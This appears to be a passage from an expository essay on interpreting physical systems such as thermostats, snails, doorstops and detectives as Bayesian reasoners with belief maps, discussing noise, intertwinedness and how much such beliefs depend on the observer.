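The idea of a belief map comes from *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021). A belief map assigns to each state of a machine a probability distribution over hidden states of the world. This interpretation of the machine is consistent if, after every reading, the distribution assigned to the machine's new state is the one Bayes' theorem requires.

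A machine can have several consistent interpretations. If it counts heads and tails separately, it can be interpreted as estimating a coin's unknown bias. A machine that stores only the difference between the two counts can be interpreted as deciding between two specific biases, much as the surplus of readings tracked the hidden bit. This second interpretation also fits the machine with both counts, because the difference can be calculated from them, and nothing in that machine's dynamics shows which question it is "really" answering.

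Beliefs can also be consistent but wrong. An observer can interpret the counting machine as assuming that each reading is an independent toss, even if the readings follow a pattern, because the interpretation depends only on how the machine responds to readings, not on what produces them.

Noise is a more serious problem. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor show that a machine with finitely many states has a non-trivial interpretation only if some of its transitions are impossible. The snail, for example, may next be in or out of its shell whatever its current state and surroundings. Both outcomes can follow the same prior belief and the same evidence, so both must stand for the same new belief. The snail's two states therefore cannot stand for different beliefs about the weather, even though its behaviour helps an observer guess whether it is raining.

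The thermostat's beliefs are just as fragile. Suppose it has a one-in-a-million chance of misreading any temperature, and that a regulating set must include everything that could happen next. Every combination of thermostat state and temperature can then eventually follow from every other. If all temperatures are acceptable, the only regulating set contains all eight pairs, and the thermostat always believes that the temperature could be anything. If only 2 and 3 are acceptable, it is no longer a good regulator. Without probabilities, the account can't distinguish a nearly perfect thermostat from a useless one. Virgo and colleagues say their theorem extends easily to systems with several possible next states, but that an extension using probabilities is not obvious.

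### The doorstop and the detective

Artificial life researchers have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model, which seems to contradict the idea that every good regulator has one. Virgo and colleagues reply that such a model may be trivial, and give the example of a doorstop that holds a door open. The doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it is always the whole regulating set. This belief is that the door is in one of the states in which it stays open, and that this will still be true at the next step. The environment in the model may be complicated, but the doorstop's single state reflects none of that complexity.

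Virgo and colleagues place a detective at the other extreme, who looks for clues, questions witnesses and rules out suspects. Each discovery changes the detective's state, and the detective's next step depends on the discoveries so far. A belief map for the detective would therefore reflect real knowledge of the case. They describe the detective as highly "intertwined" with the environment, because solving the case depends on feedback between the two. Most agents of interest lie between the doorstop and the detective, and rely partly on feedback and partly on what the environment or their own bodies would do anyway.

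They do not define intertwinedness exactly, and the thermostat shows why the belief map alone can't supply a definition. The same thermostat has a belief as constant as the doorstop's when the regulating set contains all eight pairs, and a belief that changes at every step when the set contains only the cycle. A stricter goal narrows the choice, because the beliefs have to be {2} and {3} if only those temperatures are acceptable. But the timer can have these beliefs too, and it isn't intertwined with the room in any useful sense. A measure of intertwinedness would have to take into account how the agent responds when something disturbs the coupling.

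### Whose beliefs are they?

Before attributing beliefs to anything, an observer has to choose where to draw the agent's boundary, what the agent is trying to do, and how it does it. The last choice includes choosing the regulating set.

The choice of agent matters because the definition of regulation treats agent and environment nearly alike. With the regulating set that gives the thermostat the beliefs {1, 2} and {3, 4}, an observer could equally treat the room as the agent. A room at temperature 1 or 2 would then "believe" that the thermostat is ON. Virgo and colleagues accept this symmetry. Calling the thermostat the agent is part of the observer's stance, and a different observer could take a different one.

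The observer can choose which environment the beliefs are about. If a thermostat would succeed in either of two buildings, the theorem provides one interpretation in which it has a model of the first building and another in which it has a model of the second, wherever the thermostat actually is.

Virgo and colleagues largely accept the objection that the beliefs belong to the observer and not to the thermostat. They write that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, but add, following Dennett, that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system. The thermostat example supports this. There are 256 ways to assign a set of temperatures to each of its two states. If the model is the actual room, only 26 of them are consistent, including the empty case in which the thermostat has no beliefs. The dynamics rule out the other 230, regardless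 of which interpretation the observer prefers.

The reply shows that attributing beliefs isn't arbitrary, but not which of the remaining interpretations, if any, describes how the device works. Answering that requires other evidence, such as what a designer intended or what evolution favoured. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar distinction for living things. Saying that an organism has a model may only describe its behaviour, or it may make a claim about its internal organisation that needs empirical support. Even then, the model may be implicit in the organism's body or its habits of response.

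Dennett's stance is usually judged by whether talk of beliefs improves predictions. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) deliberately test instead whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs and acting optimally on them to reach a goal. The thermostat passes the consistency test in the 2025 theorem, but attributing beliefs to it doesn't improve predictions, because we can already predict everything it will do from the table of its eight transitions.

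Attributing a model to a thermostat also implies nothing about whether it has experiences. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) grants that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature in Conant and Ashby's sense, but points out that nobody thinks this makes it conscious. Their theorem is about what regulation requires, whereas the paper argues that consciousness depends on a particular kind of physical organisation, found in living things that maintain themselves.

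Virgo and colleagues suggest some ways to reduce the observer's role. One could study every possible boundary, goal and regulating set together, or score them by some numerical measure. One could also take a less arbitrary goal from biology by letting the good set contain all the states in which the system still exists. For a glider, these would be the states of the grid in which its pattern survives, but an observer would still have to decide what counts as survival.
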